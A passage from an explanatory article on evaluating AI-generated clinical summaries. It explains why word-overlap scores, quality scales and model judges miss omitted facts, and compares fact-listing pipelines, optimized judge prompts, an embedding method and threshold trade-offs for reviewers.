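Inserting facts is also more practical than looking for records that already contain them. If 2% of charts mentioned suicidal thoughts, an evaluator would have to search about 15,000 charts to find 300 that did.

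## Why common scores and model judges miss omissions

An experiment like this works only if the scorer detects missing facts. Comparing every summary with its record by hand is slow, so evaluators often use a word-overlap score, a check that the record supports each statement, an overall quality rating or a model judge. Summary A can do well on all four even though it omits the chest-pain patient's aspirin allergy.

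### Word overlap and support checks

ROUGE measures how many words, or short runs of words, a summary shares with a reference summary. Dahlberg, Käenniemi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, reviewed 37 studies of notes written by language models and found that most relied on ROUGE and a similar score, BLEU. The simplest version looks at single words:

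ROUGE-1 recall = Σ min(s(w), r(w)) / Σ r(w)

Here s(w) and r(w) are the number of times the word w appears in the summary and in the reference, respectively. Suppose the reference is summary A plus the sentence "Allergic to aspirin (throat swelling)". Summary A then contains 21 of the reference's 26 words, so its recall is 81%. A summary that kept the allergy but dropped "with type 2 diabetes (metformin)" would score the same, because it also lacks five words.

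A support check divides a summary into statements and calculates the share that the source record supports. The table applies both measures to summaries A and B and to a new summary, F, which conveys everything in the reference in different words:

> 58-year-old male, aspirin allergy (throat swells). Crushing pain from chest to left arm for two hours. Initial ECG normal. T2DM on metformin.

| Summary | Flaw | ROUGE-1 recall | Statements supported |
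|---|---|---|---|
| A | Omits the allergy | 81% | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| B | Invents a lung examination | 100% | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| F | None | 54% | 7 of 7 (100%) |

ROUGE ranks the only flawless summary last. The support check catches the invented examination but can't distinguish A from F. It would also give a perfect score to a summary that read only "Man, 58", because leaving out a fact doesn't make the remaining statements less true. Tuning a summarizer to this score alone would reward it for dropping anything doubtful.

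Dahlberg and colleagues found the same weakness in overlap scores when they altered synthetic notes. The scores fell when they deleted content, but also when they reworded it without changing the meaning. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* defends ROUGE because clinical notes usually state medications, findings and diagnoses in exact terms. That is true of a drug name like "aspirin", but ROUGE gives "aspirin" no more weight than "the". In a 500-word reference, omitting a five-word allergy sentence would lower recall by only one percentage point.

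An overlap score also doesn't show which facts are missing. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, the average ROUGE-1 score was 0.25, but the researchers had to examine the summaries to see what the model had left out, and they found no consistent pattern. Software that removes names from patient records can also delete clinical details. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) had clinical experts check an automated metric that measures such losses, and it was poor at identifying the clinically significant ones.

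### Overall quality scales

Raters in the Annals study of 11 scribes used the modified PDQI-9, a questionnaire that covers ten qualities, each worth up to five points. If a rater gave summary A the lowest mark for thoroughness and full marks for everything else, it would still score 46 out of 50. A rater who noticed the missing allergy would probably also mark down the summary's usefulness, but one who hadn't read the nurse's note might give it 50.

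The scale can still show that one group of notes is less complete than another, although an average score can't identify which notes omit an allergy. HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes* reports that the largest gap between the AI scribes and the human note-takers in the Annals study was in thoroughness, at 1.23 points out of five.

Doctors designed the PDQI-9 for notes written by people. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a successor for machine-written summaries, the PDSQI-9, which adds criteria such as relevance. Thoroughness is one of several qualities it scores, so the total can still hide a serious omission.

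Suki, a company that sells an AI scribe, argues that holistic scales are unsuitable for finding invented doses or omitted details, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*. Suki has a commercial interest in how hospitals judge scribes, but the arithmetic above supports its point.

A language model can also rate summaries on a quality scale. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries* reports that a model judge using a validated rubric agreed with physicians and cost much less. Agreement on overall quality doesn't show that the judge can find a missing fact, because two raters can give a summary the same score even if neither notices the omission.

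### A benchmark without omissions

According to *Medmarks* (2026), many researchers test error detection on MEDEC, a benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts. Some texts are correct, and each of the others contains one error that physicians labelled. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) found in *MEDEC* that recent models performed well on the benchmark, but doctors did better.

The errors in MEDEC concern the diagnosis, management, treatment, drug therapy or the organism causing an infection. Each one replaces correct content with incorrect content, as if someone had changed "metformin" to "warfarin" in the nurse's note. MEDEC contains no omissions, so a judge could score perfectly on it and still pass summary A every time. It also has no source records, so a judge has to recognize that a statement is clinically wrong instead of comparing it with what was said.

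*MedErrBench* (2026) notes that research on medical error detection depends mostly on MEDEC. Newer material can have the same gap. *MExAS* (November 2026), for example, adapts MEDEC's method to three more sets of medical exam questions, with a script that inserts a wrong answer into some of the notes.

### The August 2026 judge experiment

Fox and colleagues used their OmissionBench pairs to test GPT-5.4 as a judge of both omissions and commissions. It read one note at a time, together with a transcript. The test set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with a commission, and the 112 intact notes from which the researchers had made them.

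The researchers tested eight judge designs, one for each combination of three choices. The prompt asked the judge either to check only whether the transcript supported the note, or to check for missing information too. The judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once, or asked it eight times and averaged the answers after replacing the most extreme ones with less extreme values. They ran each design three times, for 14,568 judgements in all.

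The detection rate is the share of flawed notes that a judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound notes that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a judge that flagged every note would detect every omission. Paired discrimination is how often the judge scores a flawed note below the intact version of the same note, counting ties as half. One design ordered 27% of the omission pairs correctly and tied on 63%, which gives 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585, compared with 0.5 for chance. A hospital can't use this measure on a new note, which has no intact version to compare it with, but the measure shows whether the judge's scores carry any information about the error.

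| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
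| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design detected commissions far better than omissions. The best scored design (last row) flagged about 24 of the 293 notes with omissions in an average run and about 7 of the 112 intact ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two yes/no designs that checked completeness caught many more omissions but also flagged nearly a third of the intact notes.

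Changing the threshold for a flag would not have made these designs good at detecting omissions. Their area under the curve (AUC) for omissions was between 0.503 and 0.575, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen flawed note as worse than a randomly chosen sound one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold.

In the best design, paired discrimination on omissions was 0.526 when the note still stated the fact elsewhere, 0.607 when only a fragment survived and 0.690 when the fact was gone. Even 0.690 is well below the 0.939 for commissions, so partial removals explain only part of the gap. Differences in how the researchers built the two kinds of pair don't seem to explain the gap, because it grew from 0.305 to 0.329 for this design when they kept only the newly built omission pairs.

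Other kinds of judge showed the same pattern. G-Eval, a method that scores several named qualities separately, reached 0.890 on commissions and 0.568 on omissions. A prompt the researchers wrote to find omissions, with eight worked examples, reached only 0.639 on them. The one exception was a method that checks a list of facts one by one.

### Remedies that failed

In the table, asking about completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052 on average, but false alarms rose along with detections. Using a score instead of a yes/no answer added 0.053 and reduced both detections and false alarms. Asking eight times added 0.036. None of these changes produced a judge that could separate flawed notes from sound ones at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

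When Fox and colleagues added a request to check completeness to the judge's instructions, detection on 300 MEDEC texts rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, even though MEDEC has no omissions to find. False alarms also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%, and the AUC hardly changed (0.800 against 0.811). The judge had become more likely to flag any text, whether or not it contained an error, so reporting the detection rate alone would have given a false impression of progress.

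The researchers also tried three wordings of a judge that their company uses in production. The original prompt states that omissions are not errors.

| Wording | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Statement about omissions deleted | 0.505 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report important omissions added | 0.556 | 25.6% | 12.1% |

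Deleting the exclusion didn't help. An explicit instruction was the only wording change that raised detection without raising false alarms, and even with it the judge missed three-quarters of the omissions.

Finally, they used an optimizer called GEPA, in which a model reads a judge's mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In the main test, the optimizer learned from 45 consultations and used another 20 to choose which prompts to keep. On 47 unseen consultations, the new prompt for the best judge design improved paired discrimination by 0.004, far less than the variation between repeated runs. An optimized prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 selection consultations but 2.3 points lower on the unseen ones. Without the unseen consultations, the researchers could have mistaken the first result for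 a general improvement.

### Other models and more reasoning

GPT-5.4 had to answer without reasoning first, in at most 1,024 tokens. Fox and colleagues chose these limits to reflect the cost and speed that routine evaluation requires, but they may have handicapped the judge. On 131 of the omission pairs, letting it reason at length raised the paired discrimination of the completeness design, scored once, from 0.570 to 0.670. The prompt with eight worked examples barely improved (0.635 to 0.649). Performance on commissions also improved, so the gap between omissions and commissions didn't close. The optimizer worked under the same limit on reasoning, and a search without it might have found a better prompt.

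A second model family did better. The researchers ran two of the eight designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the prompts unchanged. The table compares the models on the design that checks both support and completeness and gives a single score.

| Judge | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.961 | 0.683 | 19.9% | 2.1% |

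Gemini's detection rate clearly exceeded its false-alarm rate in all three runs, which was not true of any GPT-5.4 design. If Gemini had flagged every note it scored below 10, it would have caught 44.9% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. But the researchers calculated that threshold after seeing the scores, and it works only because Gemini gave most intact notes exactly 10. Gemini also can't run with reasoning switched off, so part of its advantage may come from the small amount of reasoning it did.

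The finding that a judge can't usefully flag omissions in single notes therefore applies only to GPT-5.4 at these settings. The gap between commissions and omissions is more robust because it appeared in both model families. Both models now have successors, which may detect more.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, an evaluation company that could benefit if buyers stop trusting ordinary model judges. But the researchers published their prompts and judgements, and Composo's own production judge was among those that did badly.

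### Why a gap may be hard to detect

One reason model judges miss omissions may be that language models have trouble identifying missing text, even when they have the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 models both the original and shortened versions, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100.

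Three of the models also had to find lines the researchers had added. They scored about 99.5 on poems with added lines, but between 30.2 and 73.5 on poems with missing ones. The added lines came from Harry Potter books and would stand out in most poems, so a model could find them without comparing the two versions. The gap would be smaller with less obvious additions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from other parts of its input. Each token has a vector called a key. When the model processes a token, it compares a query vector q with the keys and gives token j the weight

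aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the length of the vectors. A token whose key matches the query closely gets a large weight and contributes more to the result. A missing line has no tokens and so no keys, which leaves nothing for the query to match. The weights also always add up to 1, so a search that finds no match still returns a mixture of whatever is there.

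To find the flaw in summary A, a model therefore has to start from the allergy in the nurse's note, search the summary for it and find it missing. It has to repeat this for every other fact that might matter.

To test the idea, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something.

| Model | Average F1, no marker | Average F1, with marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
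| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The improvement is consistent with the attention hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a marker shows where to look, which would help any reader, including a person. The models still made many mistakes with the markers in place, so they had other difficulties too. An evaluator also can't use markers on a clinical summary, because placing them requires knowing what is missing.

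AbsenceBench tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, and its task differs from judging a summary. The task uses exact deletions, whereas a summary is supposed to leave out most of the source and rewords nearly all of what it keeps. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could solve their benchmark and still miss omissions of meaning.

### Evidence from other researchers

The closest match to the judge experiment comes from TriBench-Ko, the benchmark of Korean court work, where GPT-5.4 also did far better on hallucinations than on omissions. Fox and colleagues used the same model, but a different group ran this test on a different kind of document.

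Other results vary in strength and direction. Fox and colleagues cite *Judging is not enumerating* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which models reviewing answer keys caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Fox and colleagues also report that the model judge in Dahlberg's experiment still responded to deletions, but only about half as strongly as to modifications, in three languages. Hussain and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a study of mental health chatbots, where scores were better for omissions than for hallucinations. Their measure, F1, depends on how common each error is, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the others.

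In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges could identify incomplete chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B on two collections of 540 and 1,281 answers. After they excluded one circular comparison, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all answers.

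In tests by DeLucia and colleagues, adding worked examples to the prompt had mixed effects on judges' ability to tell complete answers from incomplete ones. On the larger collection, using a three-point scale, examples raised Llama's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58. DeLucia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that examples made judges more likely to call an answer incomplete without improving this ability.

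The study supports the finding that judges are poor at assessing completeness, but it doesn't replicate the gap, because it didn't test added errors. The task is also more open-ended, since no source record defines what a chatbot's answer should contain. For the larger collection, another model, GPT-4.1, applied clinicians' criteria to decide which answers were complete.

The study also used a GPT-5 Mini classifier to compare the reasons behind each verdict. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, the classifier found that their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For example, a clinician marked an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete because it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's reason was that the answer said too little about when to stop exercising and which conditions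 make lifting unsafe. An accuracy score would count the judge's verdict as correct, but a developer who revised the answer to fit the judge's reason would still leave out the clinician's warning.

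## Detecting omissions by listing facts and checking each one

A detector can list the facts in the source record and then look for each one in the summary. This gives the model something specific to search for, such as whether the note records that penicillin gives the patient hives, which it lacks when asked only whether anything is missing. MED-OMIT scored omissions this way in 2023. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested whether the same approach could make up for the weakness of ordinary model judges. It helped considerably, but their most sensitive method still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

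### One consultation, step by step

Here is an invented telephone consultation:

> A woman tells her doctor that passing urine has burned for three days. She has no fever or back pain. Penicillin once gave her hives. The doctor suspects a bladder infection, prescribes 100 mg of nitrofurantoin twice a day for three days, and tells her to ring the same day if she gets a fever or back pain. She is going to Wales on Friday.

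And here is the scribe's note:

> Burning on passing urine for three days. No fever or back pain. Likely bladder infection. Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for three days. Safety-net advice given.

Fox and colleagues' pipeline starts with extraction, in which Claude Opus 5 reads the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, each with its supporting evidence. Like the model that wrote the benchmark's fact sheets, it is not given the note.

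Each item should contain only one fact, so that a checker can give a clear verdict on it. The extraction prompt in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) requires each claim to make a single, indivisible assertion that makes sense on its own. "Penicillin causes hives, so the doctor chose nitrofurantoin" would break that rule because it makes more than one assertion. A model can also drop or alter clinical details when it turns text into facts, and if it misses the allergy, no later step will look for it. Lin and colleagues check whole sentences from the source notes instead, partly to avoid such errors.

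GPT-5.5 then audits the list against the transcript and removes facts that are unsupported, repeated or too trivial for a note. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral, using the study's severity rubric. In the main test of the pipeline, extraction produced an average of 39.2 facts per note, and 37.6 remained after the audit.

GPT-5.4 then receives the note and the list and decides whether the note conveys each fact fully, partly or not at all. Its input excludes the severity grades because they might lead it to check some facts more thoroughly than others.

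| Fact from the transcript | Audit | Verdict on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Burning when passing urine | Critical | Full |
| Symptoms began three days ago | Supporting | Full |
| No fever or back pain | Critical | Full |
| Penicillin causes hives | Critical | Absent |
| Suspected bladder infection | Critical | Full |
| Nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for three days | Critical | Full |
| Ring the same day if fever or back pain develops | Critical | Partial |
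| Going to Wales on Friday | Removed | – |

GPT-5.5 rechecks every fact that GPT-5.4 judged absent, and it can overturn the verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact. In the test, it overturned 79 of 299 verdicts, but this made no measurable difference to how well the pipeline separated flawed notes from sound ones.

Finally, the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. Here the flag would show that the penicillin reaction is missing, that the model rated it critical, and what the patient said about it. If the scribe had recorded the reaction, the note would have passed. "Safety-net advice given" conveys part of the last instruction, so it doesn't trigger a flag, even though the next doctor can't tell from it which symptoms the patient is watching for.

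### From verdicts to a flag

The usual way to combine verdicts is to average them into a coverage score. This score is poor at detecting single omissions, because losing one fact in 38 lowers it by less than three percentage points. In the main test, average coverage was 95.3% for sound notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

That test used 131 notes with an omission and 47 sound ones, all from consultations that the researchers had not used to optimize their prompts. With its threshold set for a 2.1% false-alarm rate, the coverage score detected 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, detected 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

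Fox and colleagues devised the rule after seeing those verdicts, so it might have fit them by chance. But it did slightly better on the benchmark's other 162 omissions, detecting 27.8%. Over the whole benchmark, the pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission, 39.7% of notes that had lost a critical fact, and 2.7% of sound notes.

The main test produced one false alarm, a flag for the missing age of a 74-year-old patient. The age was missing from the supposedly sound note, but the flag counts as a false alarm because the physician author considered the age supporting, not critical. This physician reviewed ten of the facts that had triggered flags and eventually judged six critical and four supporting. The flags therefore pointed to facts worth recording, even where the pipeline graded them too severely.

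The rule depends heavily on those grades. When the researchers also let missing supporting facts trigger a flag, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline flagged 35.7% of sound notes.

### A single prompt with room to reason

The other working method is a single prompt, which the prompt optimizer GEPA wrote in an early run. It told the judge to make a mental list of the important facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained them. None of the prompts GEPA started from included that step.

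The usual limit on reasoning left the judge little room to make a list, and the prompt barely distinguished bad notes from sound ones. On the benchmark, it flagged 23.0% of notes with an omission and 21.9% of sound notes. Fox and colleagues later ran the same prompt with extended reasoning and a limit of 12,000 tokens. The judge then gave most sound notes a perfect 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below 10.

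| | Pipeline | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact, its severity and a transcript quote | A score below 10 |

The difference in detection is unlikely to be due to chance. The prompt found an omission in 25 consultations where the pipeline found none, and the reverse happened in 7. The difference in false alarms is less certain because it is based on ten flags in total.

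Neither method can easily be adjusted to match the other. Lowering the prompt's threshold by one point cut its false-alarm rate to 0.9%, but its detection rate fell to 14.3%.

The tenfold difference in cost applies when the pipeline checks one note per consultation and the prompt is run once. The pipeline's price falls to $0.14 if about four notes share the same extraction and audit, as they did in the main test. The prompt's results in the table needed three calls, which would cost up to $0.14. A single run of the prompt detected between 38.6% and 41.0% of omissions, with false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%. Both methods cost far more than one call to an ordinary judge, which costs less than half a cent.

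The pipeline's flags also save the reader work. A doctor who learns that a clindamycin allergy is missing can check that in seconds, but with only a score of 9, the doctor would have to reread the whole note against the transcript. The optimized prompt also requires the judge to list what is missing, with a severity grade and a reason for each item. But Fox and colleagues treat the judge's flag as only a score and don't report whether those lists are accurate.

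A stronger judge reduces the pipeline's advantage. When the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro for the fact checks, the pipeline detected 22.1% of the omissions in the main test. An ordinary Gemini judge that scored the whole note detected 16.5% at the same 2.1% false alarm rate.

### What produces the improvement

The pipeline differs from an ordinary judge in several ways, and Fox and colleagues ran controls to find out which ones matter. The table gives paired discrimination on omissions, where chance is 0.5.

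| Method | What it checks | Paired, omissions |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | A few abstract qualities | 0.568 |
| Best ordinary judge | The note as a whole | 0.634 |
| Checklist | About 25 items written for the consultation | 0.647 |
| Simple fact list | About 62 facts from the transcript | 0.817 |
| Pipeline, coverage score | About 38 audited facts | 0.795 |

Breaking the judgement into abstract criteria didn't help, and the 25-item checklist barely did. The simple fact list, which follows a recipe from RAGAS, an open-source library for evaluating model output, produced the strongest signal in the table. But its natural rule is to flag any note that doesn't fully cover every fact, and this flagged 98.7% of sound notes because no real note contains all 62 facts. With a threshold on the coverage score instead, it detected 20.9% of omissions with 10.0% false alarms. A list needs to be reasonably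 complete, but it takes the audit and the severity grades to keep false alarms low.

The fact list explains only part of the pipeline's improvement over an ordinary judge. On the 131 omissions in the main test, an ordinary judge that gave one overall score reached 0.570. With the pipeline's fact list in its prompt, it reached 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which judges each fact present or absent but has no audit, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the gain, and separate verdicts for most of the rest. This split is approximate because the 0.634 comes from a single run, and the same judge without the list varied between 0.508 and 0.603.

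Extra reasoning doesn't explain the gain either. An ordinary judge that had the fact list and used extended reasoning scored 0.699, well below the simpler pipeline, whose checker did no reasoning.

The controls support the pipeline better than they support the optimized prompt. Fox and colleagues argue that fact-listing emerged independently in the two methods, which would be good evidence that it works. But with extended reasoning, a plain prompt that asked only about support and completeness matched the optimized one on paired discrimination (0.670 against 0.669). The researchers didn't test whether the plain prompt would also give sound notes a perfect 10. If it did, the optimized prompt's success might come more from reasoning than from listing facts.

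### Facts stated elsewhere and facts that were never said

Both methods fail when the note still states the missing fact elsewhere. Of the 57 such notes in the benchmark, the pipeline flagged none and the optimized prompt flagged four (7.0%), close to its false-alarm rate. The prompt flagged 53.3% of notes in which no part of the fact remained and 27.9% of those in which a fragment remained.

The pipeline doesn't flag a fact recorded in the wrong section, because it looks for each fact anywhere in the note. The instructions for the simpler version explicitly accept a fact in an unexpected section. If the scribe had left the allergy section blank but written "avoid penicillin, previous hives" in the plan, "present" would be a correct answer. Fox and colleagues suggest that checking coverage section by section might catch such notes, but they haven't tested it.

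The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented content, because an added falsehood doesn't remove any fact from the list. Its coverage score was 0.661 on commissions, compared with 0.939 for the best ordinary judge. The optimized prompt scored 0.978, probably because it also has the judge compare every statement in the note with the transcript. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a separate check that the transcript supports the note.

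### Whether the benchmark favours the pipeline

The pipeline closely resembles the process that built the benchmark. Both extract facts from a transcript, audit the list and compare it with a note. They also share models, since Opus 5 wrote most of the benchmark's fact sheets and GPT-5.5 helped to verify its omissions. The pipeline may therefore be better at finding the kind of fact that this process removes than at finding other omissions.

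Fox and colleagues reply that the simple fact list did just as well in the main test, at 0.801, with different prompts and with GPT-5.4 extracting the facts. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on shared prompts or models, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for fact-listing in general, because the simple list also starts from the transcript. They add that their extraction method recovered nearly all the facts on human-written sheets, so the lists aren't peculiar to one model. They also cite the study of medical chatbots by DeLucia and colleagues, which is weaker support because it didn't test a fact-listing pipeline.

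Their most striking evidence comes from a physician who reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which method had given which verdict, or whether the researchers had edited the note, and agreed with the pipeline all ten times. If each choice had been a coin toss, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 500 tries (p = 0.002). In two cases, the ordinary judge's verdict might have been due to a different error in the note, but the physician also agreed with the pipeline on the other eight.

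However, the physician was the study's lead author and had designed the pipeline. In six of the ten notes, the pipeline had named the fact that the researchers had deleted, such as a clindamycin allergy. The physician agreed that those facts were missing, but the researchers already knew this because they had deleted them. A stronger test would use omissions that nobody had planted.

### Notes from commercial scribes

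Fox and colleagues' census of three commercial scribes provided such omissions. The researchers ran their methods on all 87 census notes with a verified omission and on 174 notes in which no error had been found in the census. They used the same rules as on the benchmark.

| Method | Benchmark: detected | Benchmark: false alarms | Scribe notes: detected | Scribe notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
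| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Optimized prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose, but false alarms rose much faster for the two new methods. The researchers had repaired the benchmark's sound notes until they contained nearly every fact on their sheets, but scribe notes aren't repaired this way. The pipeline judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each scribe note, compared with 1.1 in the main test. The optimized prompt gave a perfect 10 to only 55.8% of the scribe notes without a known error, compared with at least 90% of the benchmark's sound notes.

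This partly supports the worry about the benchmark. The pipeline's false-alarm rate of 2.7% depended on notes that the researchers had completed against a very similar list of facts. But the 22.4% rate for the scribe notes is an upper limit, because the strict census missed many errors and some of the "false" alarms were probably correct. The detection rates should also be read with caution, because the 87 notes contain 284 verified errors of all kinds and a low score from the optimized prompt may reflect something other than the omission.

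The pipeline's flags can be checked more directly because each identifies a fact. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes, and in 34 of them a fact it flagged matched an omission verified in the census. Matches were based on shared words, and a stricter cut-off reduced the 34 to 26. The census also used Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, so the agreement isn't fully independent. But nobody had planted these omissions, so the matches are better evidence for the pipeline than the physician's ten verdicts.

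The optimized prompt performed better after the researchers reset its threshold. When they flagged only scores below 8, it detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 5.2% of the others. The ordinary judge detected slightly fewer omissions and raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The new threshold would probably perform worse in practice, since the researchers chose it using the same notes they tested it on. They didn't adjust the pipeline's rule, so they haven't shown that the pipeline can keep its false-alarm rate on scribe notes below 10%.

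### Looking for gaps without a language model

Sending every record through several large models is expensive, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from using an outside provider. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) proposes EmbedKDECheck, a method that runs on an ordinary laptop processor. It looks for words in the source record that are unlike anything in the summary, without extracting facts or asking a model any questions.

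The method represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. It then estimates how densely the summary's words fill the space around any point x:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the summary's n words, and K is a bell-shaped function that is largest at zero. The density is high near the summary's words and low far from them. A source word's omission score is the lowest density at any summary word, divided by the density at the source word. A score above 1 means the source word lies in a sparser region than any summary word. The summary's score is the highest score of any source word.

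In the paper's example, the report reads "The patient underwent hepatectomy and showed no postoperative infection", and the summary reads "The patient underwent surgery." The words "hepatectomy" and "infection" fall in sparse regions, so the method marks them as omitted topics.

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested the method on 674 synthetic French medical reports. GPT-4 wrote a complete summary of each report and a second summary from a copy with about half the sentences removed.

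| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedKDECheck | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Comparison with eight other GPT-4 summaries | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 asked whether anything important is missing | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Recall is the detection rate. If half of the test summaries were flawed, as the paper's description implies, the first row corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 7%. (Another row in the paper's results is impossible for a test set split that way, so this is a rough estimate.)

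The 88% detection rate for flawed summaries came from a much easier task than the optimized prompt's 36.9%. The flawed summaries lacked half of the report's sentences, whereas most notes in OmissionBench lack only one fact. Two surgeons who labelled a sample matched the intended labels 95% of the time. Oukelmoun and colleagues removed so much because smaller cuts often produced minor omissions or none, and they acknowledge that subtle omissions may be harder to detect.

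The method also doesn't model clinical importance, as Lin and colleagues point out. In the bladder infection example, "Wales" might score higher than "hives" because nothing in the note resembles a place name. "Penicillin" might not score high because the note mentions another antibiotic, nitrofurantoin.

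## Setting thresholds and the reviewer's workload

Someone has to decide which detector scores send a note to a reviewer, and that cut-off is the threshold. A detector that gives verdicts instead of scores has one too. The fact-listing pipeline, for example, flags a note when a critical fact is absent, so its threshold is the line between critical and supporting facts. A threshold that flags fewer notes saves reviewers time but lets more flawed notes through.

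### How often a flag is right

The value of a flag depends on how many notes are flawed in the first place. If a share b of all notes has an omission, and the detector has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of its flags that are right is

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

In their census of scribes, Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes. At that rate, 154 of every 1,000 notes would have an omission and 846 would not. The table shows how the pipeline and the optimized prompt would perform on those 1,000 notes if their benchmark results held.

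| Detector and threshold | Flawed notes found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, critical fact missing | 38 | 23 | 62% |
| Pipeline, critical or supporting fact missing | 91 | 302 | 23% |
| Optimized prompt, score below 10 | 57 | 52 | 52% |
| Optimized prompt, score below 9 | 22 | 8 | 74% |

Loosening the pipeline's rule finds 53 more flawed notes but adds 279 false alarms, or about five for each additional flawed note. Tightening the prompt's threshold avoids about 45 false alarms but misses 35 more flawed notes. The better setting depends on how long a false alarm takes to dismiss and how much harm a missed omission could do.

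An unflagged note is only slightly less likely than an average note to have an omission. At its usual setting, the pipeline leaves 939 notes unflagged, and 116 of them (12%) have an omission. Of the notes the prompt leaves unflagged, 11% have one. A clinician who checked only the flagged notes would miss most of the omissions.

Precision also changes with the share of notes that are flawed. On the benchmark, where flawed notes outnumber sound ones, 72 of the pipeline's 75 flags were right (96%). If only 5% of notes were flawed, 32% of the pipeline's flags would be right, and 24% of the prompt's. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of the test notes were flawed to interpret a high precision figure. The 15.4% figure is uncertain because the census counted omissions by a strict standard, and a more lenient reviewer would have counted more.

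The detection and false-alarm rates also change with the notes being checked. Both detectors raised far more false alarms when Fox and colleagues ran them on real scribe notes. If 154 of every 1,000 notes were flawed, only 30% of the pipeline's flags and 26% of the prompt's would be correct, although some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions. Resetting the prompt's threshold on those notes would bring its share of correct flags back to 53%. A hospital therefore has to set the threshold using its own records.

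### How CARE scores a sentence

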